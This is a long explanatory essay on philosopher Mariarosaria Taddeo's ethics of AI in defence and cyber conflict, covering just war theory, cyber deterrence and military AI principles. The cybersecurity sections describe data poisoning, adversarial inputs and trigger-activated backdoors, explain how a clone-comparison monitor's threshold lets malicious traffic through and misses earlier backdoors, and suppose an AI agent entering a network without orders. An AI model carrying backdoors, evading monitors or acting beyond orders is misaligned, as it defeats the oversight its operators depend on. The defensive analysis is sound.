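# Mariarosaria Taddeo on the ethics of AI in defence and cyber conflict

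## Taddeo's work and the just war ideas behind it

Mariarosaria Taddeo is a philosopher and the Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at the Oxford Internet Institute. Taddeo writes about the ethics of digital technology in war and national defence, including when one state may attack another's computers, which military tasks people may hand to artificial intelligence, and who is responsible for what it does. This work is based on just war theory and information ethics. Just war theory is the old tradition about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Information ethics is a recent theory from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a frequent co-author of Taddeo's, that extends moral concern to data and software.

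Taddeo's early papers dealt with trust, both online and between artificial agents (programs that act without step-by-step instruction). From 2012 Taddeo wrote about information warfare, then the deterrence of cyber attacks, and then AI in defence. The biography accompanying Taddeo's London lecture *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (2024) lists more than 150 articles, a project on the regulation of cyber conflict for NATO's cyber defence centre, a seat on the UK Ministry of Defence's ethics advisory panel since 2022, and a project on principles for military AI funded by Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* (2025), Taddeo said the latest book brought together about 16 years of work. Taddeo also said that defence officials had wanted a single approach to ethics rather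 than separate ones for cyber and procurement.

### Just war theory

In an interview in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Taddeo and Sutcliffe (2025) trace the just war tradition back to Cicero and Thomas Aquinas. The tradition covers the decision to go to war, conduct during the war and conduct afterwards. A state may go to war only if it has a right cause, normally self-defence, if war is its last resort, and if war is expected to do more good than harm. The rules for conduct during war underpin international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). The four principles that matter most here are necessity, distinction, proportionality and humanity.

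Suppose an army wants to stop ammunition trucks from crossing a bridge beside a village. Necessity allows the commander to use only the force that a legitimate military aim requires; if the trucks have switched to another road, bombing the bridge is unjustified. Distinction means aiming at the trucks and the bridge that carries them, never at the villagers. Proportionality requires the commander to compare the civilian harm the strike will probably cause with the military gain, and to call off the strike if the harm would be excessive. The commander might instead wait until night, when nobody walks across. Humanity rules out suffering that serves no military purpose, so the army may not choose a weapon because it makes wounds worse, and it must care for the drivers who survive.

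These principles can conflict. In the podcast, Taddeo warned that a state which treats necessity as absolute will violate proportionality and distinction. Still, the commander at the bridge knows what to count, because the trucks, villagers and masonry are physical, and so is the damage to them.

### Why the principles strain in cyberspace

In *Information Warfare* (2012), Taddeo defined information warfare as a state's military use of information and communication technologies to disrupt or control an enemy's resources, with varying levels of violence. The definition covers cyber attacks, robotic weapons and the networks that connect units on a battlefield. Taddeo considers such warfare distinctive because it is "transversal", meaning that it crosses the usual lines between physical and non-physical targets, human and artificial fighters, and soldiers and civilians. In 2007, attackers disabled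 Estonian institutions' websites by flooding them with traffic, without causing bloodshed. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, spread on USB sticks, took over industrial control software and damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

In *Information Warfare and Just War Theory*, Taddeo (2014) examined three principles that are hard to apply to such attacks, starting with last resort. If two states are close to war and one could end the crisis by disabling the other's information networks without casualties, just war theory still forbids this as a first strike, even though the state that obeys will probably have to fight a bloody war later. Taddeo refuses to class the bloodless attack as espionage, which the theory does not cover, because armies combine bloodless and violent action. When Israel bombed Syria in 2007, for example, it may also have used a computer program to hide its aircraft from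 Syrian radar. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, though, Taddeo concedes that the difficulty comes from the lack of bloodshed rather than the use of computers, so any bloodless first strike would raise it.

"More good than harm" has a deeper problem, which is how to define harm. If harm means casualties and wreckage, a purely digital attack causes almost none, and nearly any military aim will outweigh it. Taddeo's example is the destruction of a database of rare historical records, which passes the test by default. In the bridge example, the army might instead leave the bridge standing and wipe the server that schedules the trucks and also holds the village's land registry. It is hard to say how the loss of a registry compares with a military gain, but it would be strange to count the loss as zero. Taddeo saw the same gap in the Tallinn Manual, an experts' guide to how international law applies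 in cyberspace. In *What Ethics Has To Do With the Regulation of Cyberwarfare*, a summary of one of Taddeo's articles, Klinger writes that Taddeo criticised the manual for not accounting for intangible databases and networks.

Distinction is also harder to maintain because anybody with the skills can join an attack from home, without a uniform, and carry on with civilian life. The 2012 paper argues that this creates a dilemma. A state that takes distinction seriously may feel entitled to watch an entire population to find the hidden fighters, sacrificing everybody's privacy, while a state that gives up on distinction may treat everybody as a target.

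### The answer from information ethics

Taddeo concludes that just war theory is necessary but not sufficient, because it gives moral standing only to human beings. Floridi's theory gives some moral standing to everything that exists. A person, a program and the Colosseum are all informational entities with a minimal right to exist and flourish, which stronger claims can override. Together, these entities and their relations make up the "infosphere". In this theory, evil is "entropy", meaning the corruption or destruction of informational entities rather than entropy in the physical sense. Moral agents ought to avoid causing entropy, prevent and remove it, and help the infosphere flourish. Although all entities start with equal rights, the value of each depends on what it can contribute to the whole.

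From this Taddeo derives three principles of just information warfare, in the 2014 chapter and again in a journal version that reached print in 2016:

1. A state may wage it only against entities that endanger or disrupt the well-being of the infosphere.
2. A state may wage it to preserve that well-being.
3. A state may not wage it to promote that well-being.

Taddeo compares the permitted role to that of the police, who stop committed or imminent crimes but do not set out to beautify the city. Her account gives different answers in the three hard cases. It permits an early cyber strike that averts a conventional war, because the war would cause more entropy. It judges harm by comparing the state of the infosphere before and after, so damage to the historical archive counts. It also replaces the distinction between soldiers and civilians with one between licit and illicit targets, so anyone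 or anything that damages the infosphere forfeits protection, whether military or civilian.

This includes data in the calculation, but Taddeo offers no unit of entropy and no procedure for comparing a lost land registry with a delayed ammunition convoy. A commander therefore knows that the registry matters but not how much. The permission to strike early depends on a forecast of war made by the state that wants to strike, though Taddeo does add that the means must be proportionate and must not create more entropy than they remove. The rule about targets looks more worrying. Under humanitarian law, civilians already lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. "Endangering the infosphere" is a much looser test, and a government could stretch it to cover many journalists and activists.

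The first published objection came from a security scholar at King's College London. Stevens (2012), in *On Information Warfare*, agreed that warfare was becoming less physical but thought the definition too broad and the term out of date. Armed forces had largely replaced "information warfare" with narrower labels, and a drone, though it depends on computers, is not an informational weapon in any ordinary sense. Stevens also worried that calling cyberspace a "domain", like land, sea, air and space, encourages governments to seek dominion over it. Stevens did not challenge the just war argument itself. Taddeo kept the wide definition in 2014 and defended it by analogy. Just war theory applies to both swords and nuclear weapons because their users share an intent to inflict physical damage, so the ethics of information warfare should likewise begin from the shared intent to disrupt and leave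 the differences between a virus and a robot for later. This is a fair reply to the complaint about breadth, but it does not address the worry about dominion, and Taddeo's chapter opens by describing cyberspace as the fifth domain of war.

A more basic challenge is whether the new theory is needed. In *Just cyber war?*, Sleat (2017) asks whether cyber attacks force us to abandon just war theory for special principles, and puts "the human perspective" next to information ethics in the subtitle. On a human-centred view, losing the archive harms the people who would have used it, and losing the registry harms villagers who can no longer prove what they own. Taddeo's database case shows that *physical* damage is too narrow a measure of harm, but it does not show that databases have rights. A just war theorist could accommodate the case just by widening the list of human harms.

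### Sorting military AI by purpose

The 2012 paper also introduced a method that outlasted its definition of war. The method uses Floridi's "levels of abstraction", which are explicit choices about which features of a thing to observe. A chemist and a drinker, for example, attend to different features of the same glass of wine. Taddeo started at a high level, at which robots, viruses and battlefield networks look alike, and promised to move to lower levels later. Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021) did so in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*. They look first at the purpose for which a defence organisation uses AI, and then at whatever in the system's design, development or use could go ethically wrong given that purpose.

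They start from purpose rather than technology for two reasons. People can easily turn AI to new ends, so we can learn little about the ethical stakes from the function its designer intended. The purposes of defence organisations also change slowly, while a full catalogue of AI applications and their problems would soon be out of date.

Sustainment and support, the least troubling class, covers back-office work, logistics and the security of a force's own networks. Some security software, for example, learns normal behaviour on a network and flags anomalies, even in how a particular user moves a mouse. Although no enemy is involved, this can amount to mass surveillance of staff. An AI that tests other software may also leave personnel without the skill to check it. Transparency, accountability and respect for human autonomy therefore apply even to this class.

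In adversarial and non-kinetic uses, AI acts against an opponent through data and networks. IBM's prototype of such a weapon, DeepLocker, is malware whose neural network selects the target and keeps the program disguised until it reaches that target. Such systems must meet all the requirements of the support class and several more. They need meaningful human control, which is oversight informed and timely enough to change or stop what the system does. Their users must respond proportionately, separate legitimate from illegitimate targets and offer some redress for mistakes. Users must also guard against escalation, since an opponent may answer a fast automated attack with a fiercer one.

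In adversarial and kinetic uses, AI contributes to physical force. These uses range from the US Army's ATLAS system, which helps soldiers identify threats and rank targets, to weapons that choose and attack targets with no human input. All the requirements for the first two classes still apply. The system must also meet the just war tests in their original setting of physical combat, for instance by recognising a surrender, and its users must respect the dignity of the people they fight. The responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly bear responsibility, is also most serious in this class.

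*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) does the opposite, sorting military AI by type of system and rejecting debate or regulation aimed at "AI" as such, even within a single field like defence. This approach has some merit. Taddeo and colleagues deliberately ignore whether a system is statistical or of some other kind, but in the podcast Taddeo tied unpredictability, which she called the core question, to statistical AI in particular. If so, the analysis has to consider the type of system as well as its purpose. The purpose shows how much a failure would matter, but one has to look at the technology to see how it is likely to fail.

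The classes also overlap. Taddeo puts intelligence analysis under support and help identifying targets under kinetic use, but an analyst's report about a building may be the reason somebody later bombs it.

### The book and its reviewers

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Oxford University Press, 2025), Taddeo applies this scheme to the whole field. The book's chapters, as listed in a library record, follow the three purposes. It begins with the groundwork and a chapter on principles, then covers intelligence analysis, followed by two chapters on cyber conflict and deterrence and three on autonomous weapons.

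Iraj Abid's review in Modern Diplomacy, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026), gives the fullest account of the argument. Abid finds two linked claims in the book. The first is that military AI raises graver problems than civilian AI, because systems that learn and adapt are hard to predict and the stakes are higher. The second is that ethical principles are necessary but achieve little until institutions have methods for applying them, from the purchase of a system to its retirement. Taddeo still draws on information ethics in the chapters on cyber conflict, which set out principles that should discourage attacks that destabilise the infosphere. On weapons, Taddeo concludes that a person may accept responsibility in advance for the unpredictable acts of a non-lethal autonomous weapon, but not for those of a lethal one. Taddeo does not reject military AI in general,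 and in the interview with Sutcliffe called an AI-driven defence unavoidable and said that discarding the technology would be reckless.

Abid praises the book for combining the technical literature, just war theory and defence practice, but faults it for favouring principles over detailed case studies. Taddeo admits that it is also not an introduction. In the journal *International Affairs*, Justinas Lingevičius called the framework detailed and timely, a passage quoted on a bookseller's page for the book. Floridi's praise on the same page should count for less because so much of the method is Floridi's own. Chris Deverell, a retired British general who advises defence start-ups, commended the book on the podcast and used its three purposes to argue that unpredictability is no reason to keep AI out of military logistics. Deverell complained that people in the wider debate dwell on the risks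 of using AI and say much less about the risks of going without it.

The strongest criticism is the shortage of cases. The scheme assumes that ethical risk rises from support to cyber operations to weapons. Testing this assumption would require detailed histories of real systems, especially intelligence tools whose output feeds into targeting.

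## Deterring cyber attacks and relying on AI for cybersecurity

Deterring attackers means persuading them that an attack would harm them more than it would benefit them. Nuclear strategy has rested on this idea since the Cold War, and strategists have long tried to extend it to computer networks. Soesanto, in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, traces the phrase "cyber deterrence" to a 1994 magazine article about a US Army war game. In *The limits of deterrence theory in cyberspace* (2018), Taddeo argues that the traditional theory applies poorly to cyber conflicts because they differ fundamentally from the conflicts it was meant for. She still thinks states can deter cyber attacks, but by a different method, which uses AI to retaliate. This method depends on how far AI can be relied on in cybersecurity, a question Taddeo took up with two co-authors in 2019.

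### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor model

Suppose someone blacks out a region by attacking its power company through a hijacked hospital server in a neutral country. To deter this in the traditional way, the victim would have needed to know whom to threaten and to have some means of punishing the attack or making it fail. The attacker would also have had to believe that the victim would use those means.

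Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is fairly easy with nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and the political scientist Joseph Nye points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that investigators know the isotopic signatures of those states' nuclear materials fairly well. The power company can learn much less from the hospital server. Taddeo explains in *How to Deter in Cyberspace* (2018) that attackers work in stages, route their operations through other people's machines and combine code from several sources, some of it stolen. Even knowing the country of origin does not establish who was responsible. Slow attribution weakens the response, and without attribution there is no one to threaten or punish. Nye gives the example of a theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase. Many people blamed Russia until 2015, when the US Justice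 Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

Credible signalling is harder too. A state normally earns a reputation by displaying its weapons and by its record in past conflicts. In cyberspace much of this record is missing, because states conceal the attacks they suffer, especially those they failed to stop. Unlike a missile, a cyber weapon also becomes less effective when a state displays it, because an opponent who sees how the state would break into a network learns what to repair.

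Taddeo rules out deterrence by defence because every system has flaws, a determined attacker will eventually find one, and blocking an attack rarely defeats the enemy. Retaliation might work, but it could easily escalate because others can copy and reuse cyber weapons, which are also hard to contain. Stuxnet's makers tailored it to the Iranian centrifuges, yet it spread to systems in Azerbaijan, Indonesia, India, Pakistan and the United States.

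### Hitting back at the machine

Taddeo's alternative theory of deterrence consists of target identification, retaliation and demonstration. The defender identifies the attacking machine, regardless of who is behind it, and counter-attacks it, which demonstrates that the defender can and will harm its attackers. In *Deterrence and Norms to Foster Stability in Cyberspace* (2018), Taddeo accepts that this will not deter the attack already under way, but it should deter the same opponent's next round and, over time, give the defender a reputation that makes its threats more credible. She writes that deterrence has to shift "from threatening to prevailing". Taddeo thinks AI can already do this, and cites the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, in which seven AI systems found and patched their own flaws while attacking those of their rivals.

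In the blackout, target identification would pick out the hospital server. Destroying it would harm patients in a neutral country, and the attacker would lose only a machine that it had hijacked. Taddeo calls the attacking system a justifiable target, but her account of attribution also shows why that system so often belongs to a bystander. The DARPA contest does not address this problem, since the seven systems had only one another to attack. A defender could just cut the connection or disable the malicious program instead. That would fit the principle of distinction much better, but it would hurt the attacker less and so deter less.

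### Red lines and an authority to enforce them

Taddeo does not expect deterrence to stabilise cyberspace by itself, because automated exchanges could still escalate into physical conflict. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race*, a 2018 comment in the journal *Nature*, propose three steps to prevent this:

1. States should agree on red lines between legitimate and illegitimate targets, and on what counts as a proportionate response. The EU already had criteria for identifying critical infrastructure such as health systems and water supplies, and could use them to list forbidden targets.
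2. Allies should hold "sparring" exercises to test AI defences before anyone deploys them, and should tell one another about fatal flaws in important systems.
3. An outside authority "with teeth", such as the UN Security Council, should rule on violations, and states that break the rules should face sanctions.

They wanted NATO and the EU to begin, because UN talks had collapsed in 2017. The United States had argued that the rules should build on existing law, including the law of self-defence and humanitarian law. Russia, China and Cuba replied that this would militarise cyberspace.

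The choice of the Security Council is the weakest part of the plan. Taddeo rejects a privately led body because it could not withstand political pressure from states. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and one is Russia, which Taddeo and Floridi link to NotPetya, the 2017 attack that cost Merck, Maersk and FedEx around $300 million each. Taddeo expects mistakes and failures along the way, but does not explain how the Council could rule against a permanent member.

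Attribution is a problem for the authority as well, because it would have to investigate attacks and establish who was responsible, which Taddeo elsewhere describes as problematic at best and perhaps impossible. Her two positions are compatible if attribution is merely slow, since an inquiry can take months, whereas an automatic counter-attack cannot wait that long. But in that case a state could also threaten to punish an attacker months later, and the traditional theory of deterrence regains some plausibility.

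### Nye's broader account of deterrence

Nye thinks that attribution is "a matter of degree" and that governments can often manage enough of it to deter attacks, partly because they can combine network evidence with reports from spies. The attacker also never knows how well it has hidden its identity. Convincing the public of who was responsible is harder. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, US officials at first avoided explaining how they knew who had done it, and many technical experts doubted them. The doubts faded when a leak suggested that the US had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive source.

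For Nye, the nuclear comparison sets the wrong standard. The aim of nuclear deterrence is that no attack ever happens, while cyber attacks are more like crime, which states deter imperfectly. Nor does the punishment have to be digital. A government can respond to a cyber attack with diplomatic or economic measures, or with force. Nye adds three other means of dissuasion that depend much less on attribution:

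- **Denial** makes an attack cost more time and money than it is worth.
- **Entanglement** means that the attacker would suffer from its own success. A Chinese attack on the US power grid would damage China's economy too, though North Korea, which trades little, has less to lose.
- **Norms** make an attack costly to the attacker's standing.

Taddeo's case against defence looks weak next to this. Defence can deter if enough attackers decide that the effort is not worthwhile, even though every system has flaws and defence seldom defeats an enemy. Nye grants that the intelligence agencies of major powers will get through most defences. Good defences would still stop most unsophisticated attackers and let the government concentrate on the rest.

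Nye's account is hard to test, however. Nobody had shut down a large part of the American grid by 2017. Deterrence may have been the reason, but such attacks are also difficult to carry out, and Nye admits that it is always hard to show that deterrence caused a particular outcome.

### Constant engagement

The American strategists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett drew a more radical conclusion than Taddeo. Deterrence aims to avoid contact with an opponent, but connected networks make contact constant. Fischerkeller (2017) argued in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* that the United States adopted a strategy of deterrence and restraint in 2011 and lost ground to states that did not hold back. The two recommend "persistent engagement" instead, operating continuously in cyberspace to gain advantages and shape what counts as acceptable behaviour. By 2019 this was a central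 element of US Cyber Command's strategy, as Miller and Pollard (2019) noted in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*.

Taddeo shares much of the diagnosis, and takes from Harknett the idea that attackers in cyberspace have a lasting advantage over defenders. Her "prevailing" also resembles persistent engagement more than deterrence, because it works by repeatedly harming opponents. She disagrees with Fischerkeller and Harknett mainly about rules. She wants states to negotiate limits and wants an authority to enforce them, whereas they expect limits to emerge from what states do.

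Some evidence supports their strategy. *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019), published in The Strategist, reports that American officials acknowledged that offensive operations had stopped Russian disruption of the 2018 congressional election. It argues that such operations can reinforce deterrence rather than replace it. But HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, published a warning that persistent engagement would provoke new kinds of retaliation and speed the spread of offensive cyber weapons. Taddeo has the same concerns about escalation, and they also count against her own theory of retaliation.

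Persistence and deterrence may suit different attacks. In *Cyber Persistence and National Security* (2023), Fischerkeller confined cyber persistence to campaigns that stay below the threat or use of force. Fischerkeller and Harknett have also come to recommend combining persistence, defence and deterrence. This leaves deterrence for the rare, severe attacks, for which governments have the strongest reasons to find the culprit and the widest choice of punishments. In *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, written for the British defence institute RUSI, Hurel and Mott likewise recommend tailoring strategies to particular opponents and sending credible signals about red lines. Their advice is much closer to Nye's view than to Taddeo's call to abandon the old analogies altogether.

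### The US-China incident channel

The agreement the United States and China announced in September 2026 is much more modest than what Taddeo and Floridi had in mind. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both in *Urgent* (2026).

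The channel most closely resembles the alert mechanisms in the 2018 proposals. It involves no agreed red lines, audits or sanctions, and the US government has ruled out anything like the authority that Taddeo wants. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House has not defined what counts as an incident. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

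Still, unlike sparring exercises, which involve only allies, the channel connects rivals. It could also help with attribution when an attack is accidental, though a state that attacks on purpose will not use it to confess. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, an early admission might prevent the escalation that Taddeo fears.

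### What AI adds to cybersecurity, and how it fails

Automatic retaliation requires AI that does what its owners expect, even when an opponent is trying to subvert it. In 2019, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* that nobody can assume AI will do this. They disclose in the preprint that McCutcheon worked at Dstl, which helped to fund the workshop behind the paper.

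They see three benefits. AI can test and repair software, which makes a system more robust, meaning that it is better able to keep behaving as expected when its inputs are faulty. AI can also improve the response to attacks, for instance by creating decoys, and may even counter-attack by itself. Finally, it can spot unusual activity on a network, which makes the system more resilient, or better able to withstand attacks. If AI finds enough flaws before attackers do, it might reduce the advantage that Taddeo, in her theory of deterrence, assumes attackers have over defenders.

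However, AI gives attackers a new target. Older attacks mostly stole data or broke systems, whereas an attack on an AI system can take control of it while it appears to work normally. An attacker can corrupt the data from which the system learns. In one experiment, researchers added 8% erroneous data to a system that recommended drug doses, and the doses for half the patients changed by about 75%. An attacker can also craft an input that the system misclassifies. Another method is to plant a backdoor, a hidden association that changes the system's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears, so the system passes ordinary checks until then.

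### From untestable robustness to unwarranted trust

To be sure that a system is robust, one would have to test it on every possible disturbance of its inputs. If an attacker can leave each pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image alone or make it one shade lighter or darker, there are 3<sup>784</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>374</sup>. Nobody can test them all, so tests before deployment reveal only part of how the system will behave under attack. A good record in use does not prove that the system is robust either, because it may contain a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

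Taddeo and colleagues define trustworthiness as the probability that an agent will behave as expected, given its past behaviour, together with the risk to whoever depends on it if it does not. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how the agent performs it. If nobody can assess that probability, delegating without control is too risky, so trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted. They recommend relying on AI rather than abandoning it. Reliance means delegating a task while keeping some control over it, including the power to stop it.

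A detector's error rate can be estimated without testing every case. If it makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen samples of everyday traffic, a statistician can be 95% confident that its error rate on such traffic is below about 0.03%. But attackers search for inputs that cause mistakes, and they may easily find one that almost never occurs in ordinary use. The argument against relying on such estimates is therefore sound for cybersecurity, where somebody is always searching, and much weaker for a system that predicts when a truck needs new brakes.

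It also creates a difficulty for Taddeo's theory of deterrence. A system that retaliates within seconds leaves no time to check whether an attacker has corrupted it. The defender has to slow it down or restrict in advance what it may do, and either way loses some of the speed that makes AI attractive for retaliation.

### Three requirements for reliance

Taddeo and colleagues set three requirements, which they consider essential for national security and defence but perhaps too expensive for ordinary firms. The first is that reliable suppliers develop their models in-house and collect, check and store the training data themselves, because a breach at an outside cloud service could expose the models and the data. The second is adversarial training, in which one AI system attacks another so that developers can find and repair weaknesses.

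The third is constant monitoring against a clone. The supplier keeps a copy of the system in a controlled environment and runs simulated attacks on it to establish how the system should behave. If the deployed system diverges from the clone by more than a set threshold, an alarm goes off.

They give no worked example of the threshold, so imagine that a power company's detector and its clone both examine the same million connections a day. The two disagree on 200 of them for harmless reasons, such as slight differences in what each has learned. An attacker has also corrupted the deployed detector so that it lets through five malicious connections a day that the clone would block. With a 0% threshold, every disagreement raises an alarm. At ten minutes each, the 205 alarms would take about 34 hours to investigate, more than a full day's work for four analysts, but the analysts would see all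 five intrusions. With a 0.1% threshold, there is no alarm until there are more than 1,000 disagreements. The analysts could do other work, but the attacker could send 800 malicious connections a day without setting off the alarm.

Taddeo and colleagues think a 0% threshold is workable for systems that meet the first two requirements, because harmless divergence should then be rare. If it fell to three cases a day, the analysts would have eight alarms and 80 minutes of work. Harmless divergence this rare is plausible for a frozen system, but a system that keeps learning from live traffic will diverge from its clone even if nobody attacks it.

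A more serious limitation is that comparison with the clone cannot reveal a backdoor planted before the supplier made the copy. Both versions will contain it and let the same malicious connection through, so their behaviour will not diverge. Monitoring can catch corruption that happens after copying, but only secure development, or a simulated attack that happens to expose the problem, can deal with earlier corruption.

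### Can one trust and still check?

In ordinary speech, people often say they trust someone they still check on. Parents who trust a babysitter may still phone during the evening. Taddeo and colleagues define trust in a way that excludes such checks, which lets them conclude that standards aimed at trust give up monitoring. But the EU's 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI", one of their targets, include human oversight and technical robustness among their requirements, so much of the dispute is about the word "trust". The term could still lead to harm if officials took a certificate of trustworthiness as permission to stop monitoring, but the paper offers no evidence that they do.

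Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) also recommends speaking of reliance rather than trust, but for a different reason. Ryan argues that genuine trust requires a trustee that has feelings or that people can hold responsible, and AI meets neither condition. Merely predicting that a system will perform well counts as reliance. On this view, better testing could never make AI trustworthy, whereas for Taddeo and colleagues the obstacle is a lack of evidence, which better methods might one day provide. Their version is more useful to an engineer because it indicates what would have to change.

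In-house development is still a realistic requirement for a specialised intrusion detector, but hardly for the general-purpose models that armed forces now buy. A large AI company meets part of the requirement by building its own models. But it trains them on far more text than anyone could check by hand, and Taddeo and colleagues also want models made specifically for the task. A defence ministry can reduce the risk by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, which also lets it keep a clone. It cannot do this with a model available only through the supplier's cloud.

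The claim about testing has held up better. For some software, programmers can replace testing with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. A proof can cover every input within its stated limits, which testing cannot do. But such proofs mostly concern ordinary software and properties that people can define exactly, such as the absence of certain memory errors. Nobody has defined "malicious traffic" exactly enough to prove that a learned detector identifies it correctly.

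Proofs of this kind count more strongly against Taddeo's older claim that defence cannot deter because every system has flaws to exploit. If they become common, attackers will lose whole classes of software flaws to exploit, but they can still exploit people. A senior US Cyber Command official told Nye that human error had played a part in almost every serious intrusion into American military networks.

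## Ethical principles for military AI and advice to the UK Ministry of Defence

Monitoring and adversarial training make AI safer to rely on, but a defence organisation still has to decide whether it should use AI for a particular task and who is responsible for the result. In their 2021 paper on national defence, Taddeo and colleagues proposed five ethical principles to address these questions. They began with the principles that the Defense Innovation Board had written for the US Department of Defense, the only ones a defence institution had published by then.

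### Objections to the American principles

The board wanted military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being responsible meant that people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for what AI does. Taddeo and colleagues agree, but object that the board left "appropriate" vague, which is a serious gap when a system is hard to understand or predict. They also criticise how the board divides responsibility between the people who design and buy a system, those who use it in conflict, and those who provide redress afterwards. Most unintended behaviour can be traced to design, so engineers might get nearly all the blame and commanders might take their own responsibility less seriously.

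The board chose "equitable" over "fair" because the Department of Defense does not want its fights to be fair. Taddeo and colleagues reply that an army may seek an advantage over its enemies and still owe them just treatment. But they go too far in claiming that the board considered only unfairness to the department's own personnel. In a passage they quote, the board calls for systems that minimise harm to civilians. Their complaint is stronger for enemy fighters, whom the board mentions there only as people to target more successfully.

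For traceability, the board asked for skilled staff and good records, not for systems that people can understand. Records may show who supplied a faulty system and what data it learned from, but not why it made a particular mistake. Taddeo and colleagues therefore call traceability a remedy for opaque AI rather than a solution. They welcome the demand for reliability. They also think "governable" AI, which people can switch off if it misbehaves, is a good idea, but that the board left it too vague by setting no minimum level of control. The board also omitted human autonomy, which here means the ability of staff to disagree with a machine and overrule it.

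### The five principles in a cyber operation

Suppose the army at the bridge has its cyber unit release an AI tool into the enemy's logistics network to find and disable the servers that schedule the trucks. One of those servers also holds the village's land registry.

Under the principle of *justified and overridable uses*, the unit has to show that AI is the right means. Suppose human operators would need three weeks to map the network and the tool would need two days. The unit must weigh the time saved against the risk that the tool will disable the wrong machines. It would also have to justify a decision not to use AI, because Taddeo and colleagues consider underuse a failing. The attack must also satisfy necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, though the principle does not settle how much the registry should count. The unit also needs a procedure for quickly abandoning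 the tool if it causes unwanted harm.

*Just and transparent systems and processes* should let investigators find out what went wrong. If the tool wipes the registry, they should be able to see why it classed the server as a legitimate target, who supplied the model and how it was trained. They should also be able to review its earlier missions, since a system that keeps learning may have picked up the error on one of them. Taddeo and colleagues want ethical audits to examine the people involved as well as the software. They accept that scrutiny of suppliers may have to stay secret, but want independent bodies to carry it out and to answer to the public for their assessments.

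Under the principle of *human moral responsibility*, the officer who chose to use the tool is responsible for the lost registry and cannot blame the tool, even if it behaved unpredictably. This is fair only if the officer had enough training and information to understand how the tool works and how it might fail. If harm comes from several people's individually blameless actions, all of them would be responsible under this principle.

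*Meaningful human control* has a minimal and a maximal version. At a minimum, somebody who understands the tool must supervise it and be able to shut it off in time. In the maximal version, the people in charge have technical, legal and ethical training, so that they can make an informed decision to let the tool continue. Even the minimal version rules out "fire and forget" uses, a demanding condition for cyber weapons. If the logistics network has no outside connection, the tool might still get in on a USB stick, as Stuxnet did, but then nobody could stop it. A built-in expiry date would limit the damage but would still not let anyone intervene.

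The principle of *reliable AI systems* requires that systems be monitored for as long as they operate, for instance by comparing each with a clone, as in the 2019 paper. A unit using a system against an enemy's network would have to run the clone on a mock-up of that network, but it can only guess what the real network contains, and the enemy may have filled it with decoys. If the system and its clone behave differently, the cause could be tampering or just an unfamiliar server.

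The principles can also conflict. The link that lets the unit stop the tool emits a signal the enemy can detect, and a model that is easy to explain may be worse at telling servers apart. Taddeo and colleagues expect people to make these trade-offs case by case. They do not rank the principles, and they warn against following them like an algorithm.

They also left kinetic uses, including help with identifying targets, for a later stage of their research. If the tool located the truck depot so that aircraft could bomb it, the five principles would not apply, even though the software and staff might be the same.

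### The ministry's own principles

Eight months after the paper appeared, the UK published five principles of its own in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The two lists correspond only roughly:

| Taddeo and colleagues | Ministry of Defence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Justified and overridable uses | Human-centricity | The ministry requires an assessment of effects on people, but no procedure for reversing a decision to use AI |
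| Just and transparent systems and processes | Understanding; bias and harm mitigation | The ministry considers full transparency neither desirable nor practicable, and accepts audits of a system's outputs alone |
| Human moral responsibility | Responsibility | The ministry wants clear lines of responsibility before anyone uses a system, but does not hold whole networks of blameless people responsible |
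| Meaningful human control | Part of responsibility | The ministry lets the level of control vary with context and sets no minimum |
| Reliable AI systems | Reliability | Both want continuing checks, but Taddeo and colleagues suggest specific methods |

The ministry's principles also cover every military use of AI, including weapons. The ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but Taddeo and colleagues had found the word "appropriate" too vague in the American principles. People can meet the ministry's requirement by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. The ministry argues that constant supervision would sometimes be a mistake, because a ship may have to fire at a hypersonic missile faster than a human can react.

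The ministry is stricter in one respect. It says the official in charge of a system should not accept responsibility for it unless satisfied that their control over it matches the risks, whereas Taddeo and colleagues give nobody a comparable duty to refuse.

### Taddeo's role as an adviser

The ministry's principles are similar to the paper's, but the documents do not show that the ministry took them from it. A Dstl ethics fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, funded Taddeo's and Blanchard's work on the paper, and the other two authors were Dstl staff. The paper carries a disclaimer that its contents do not represent the ministry's views or reflect its current or future policy.

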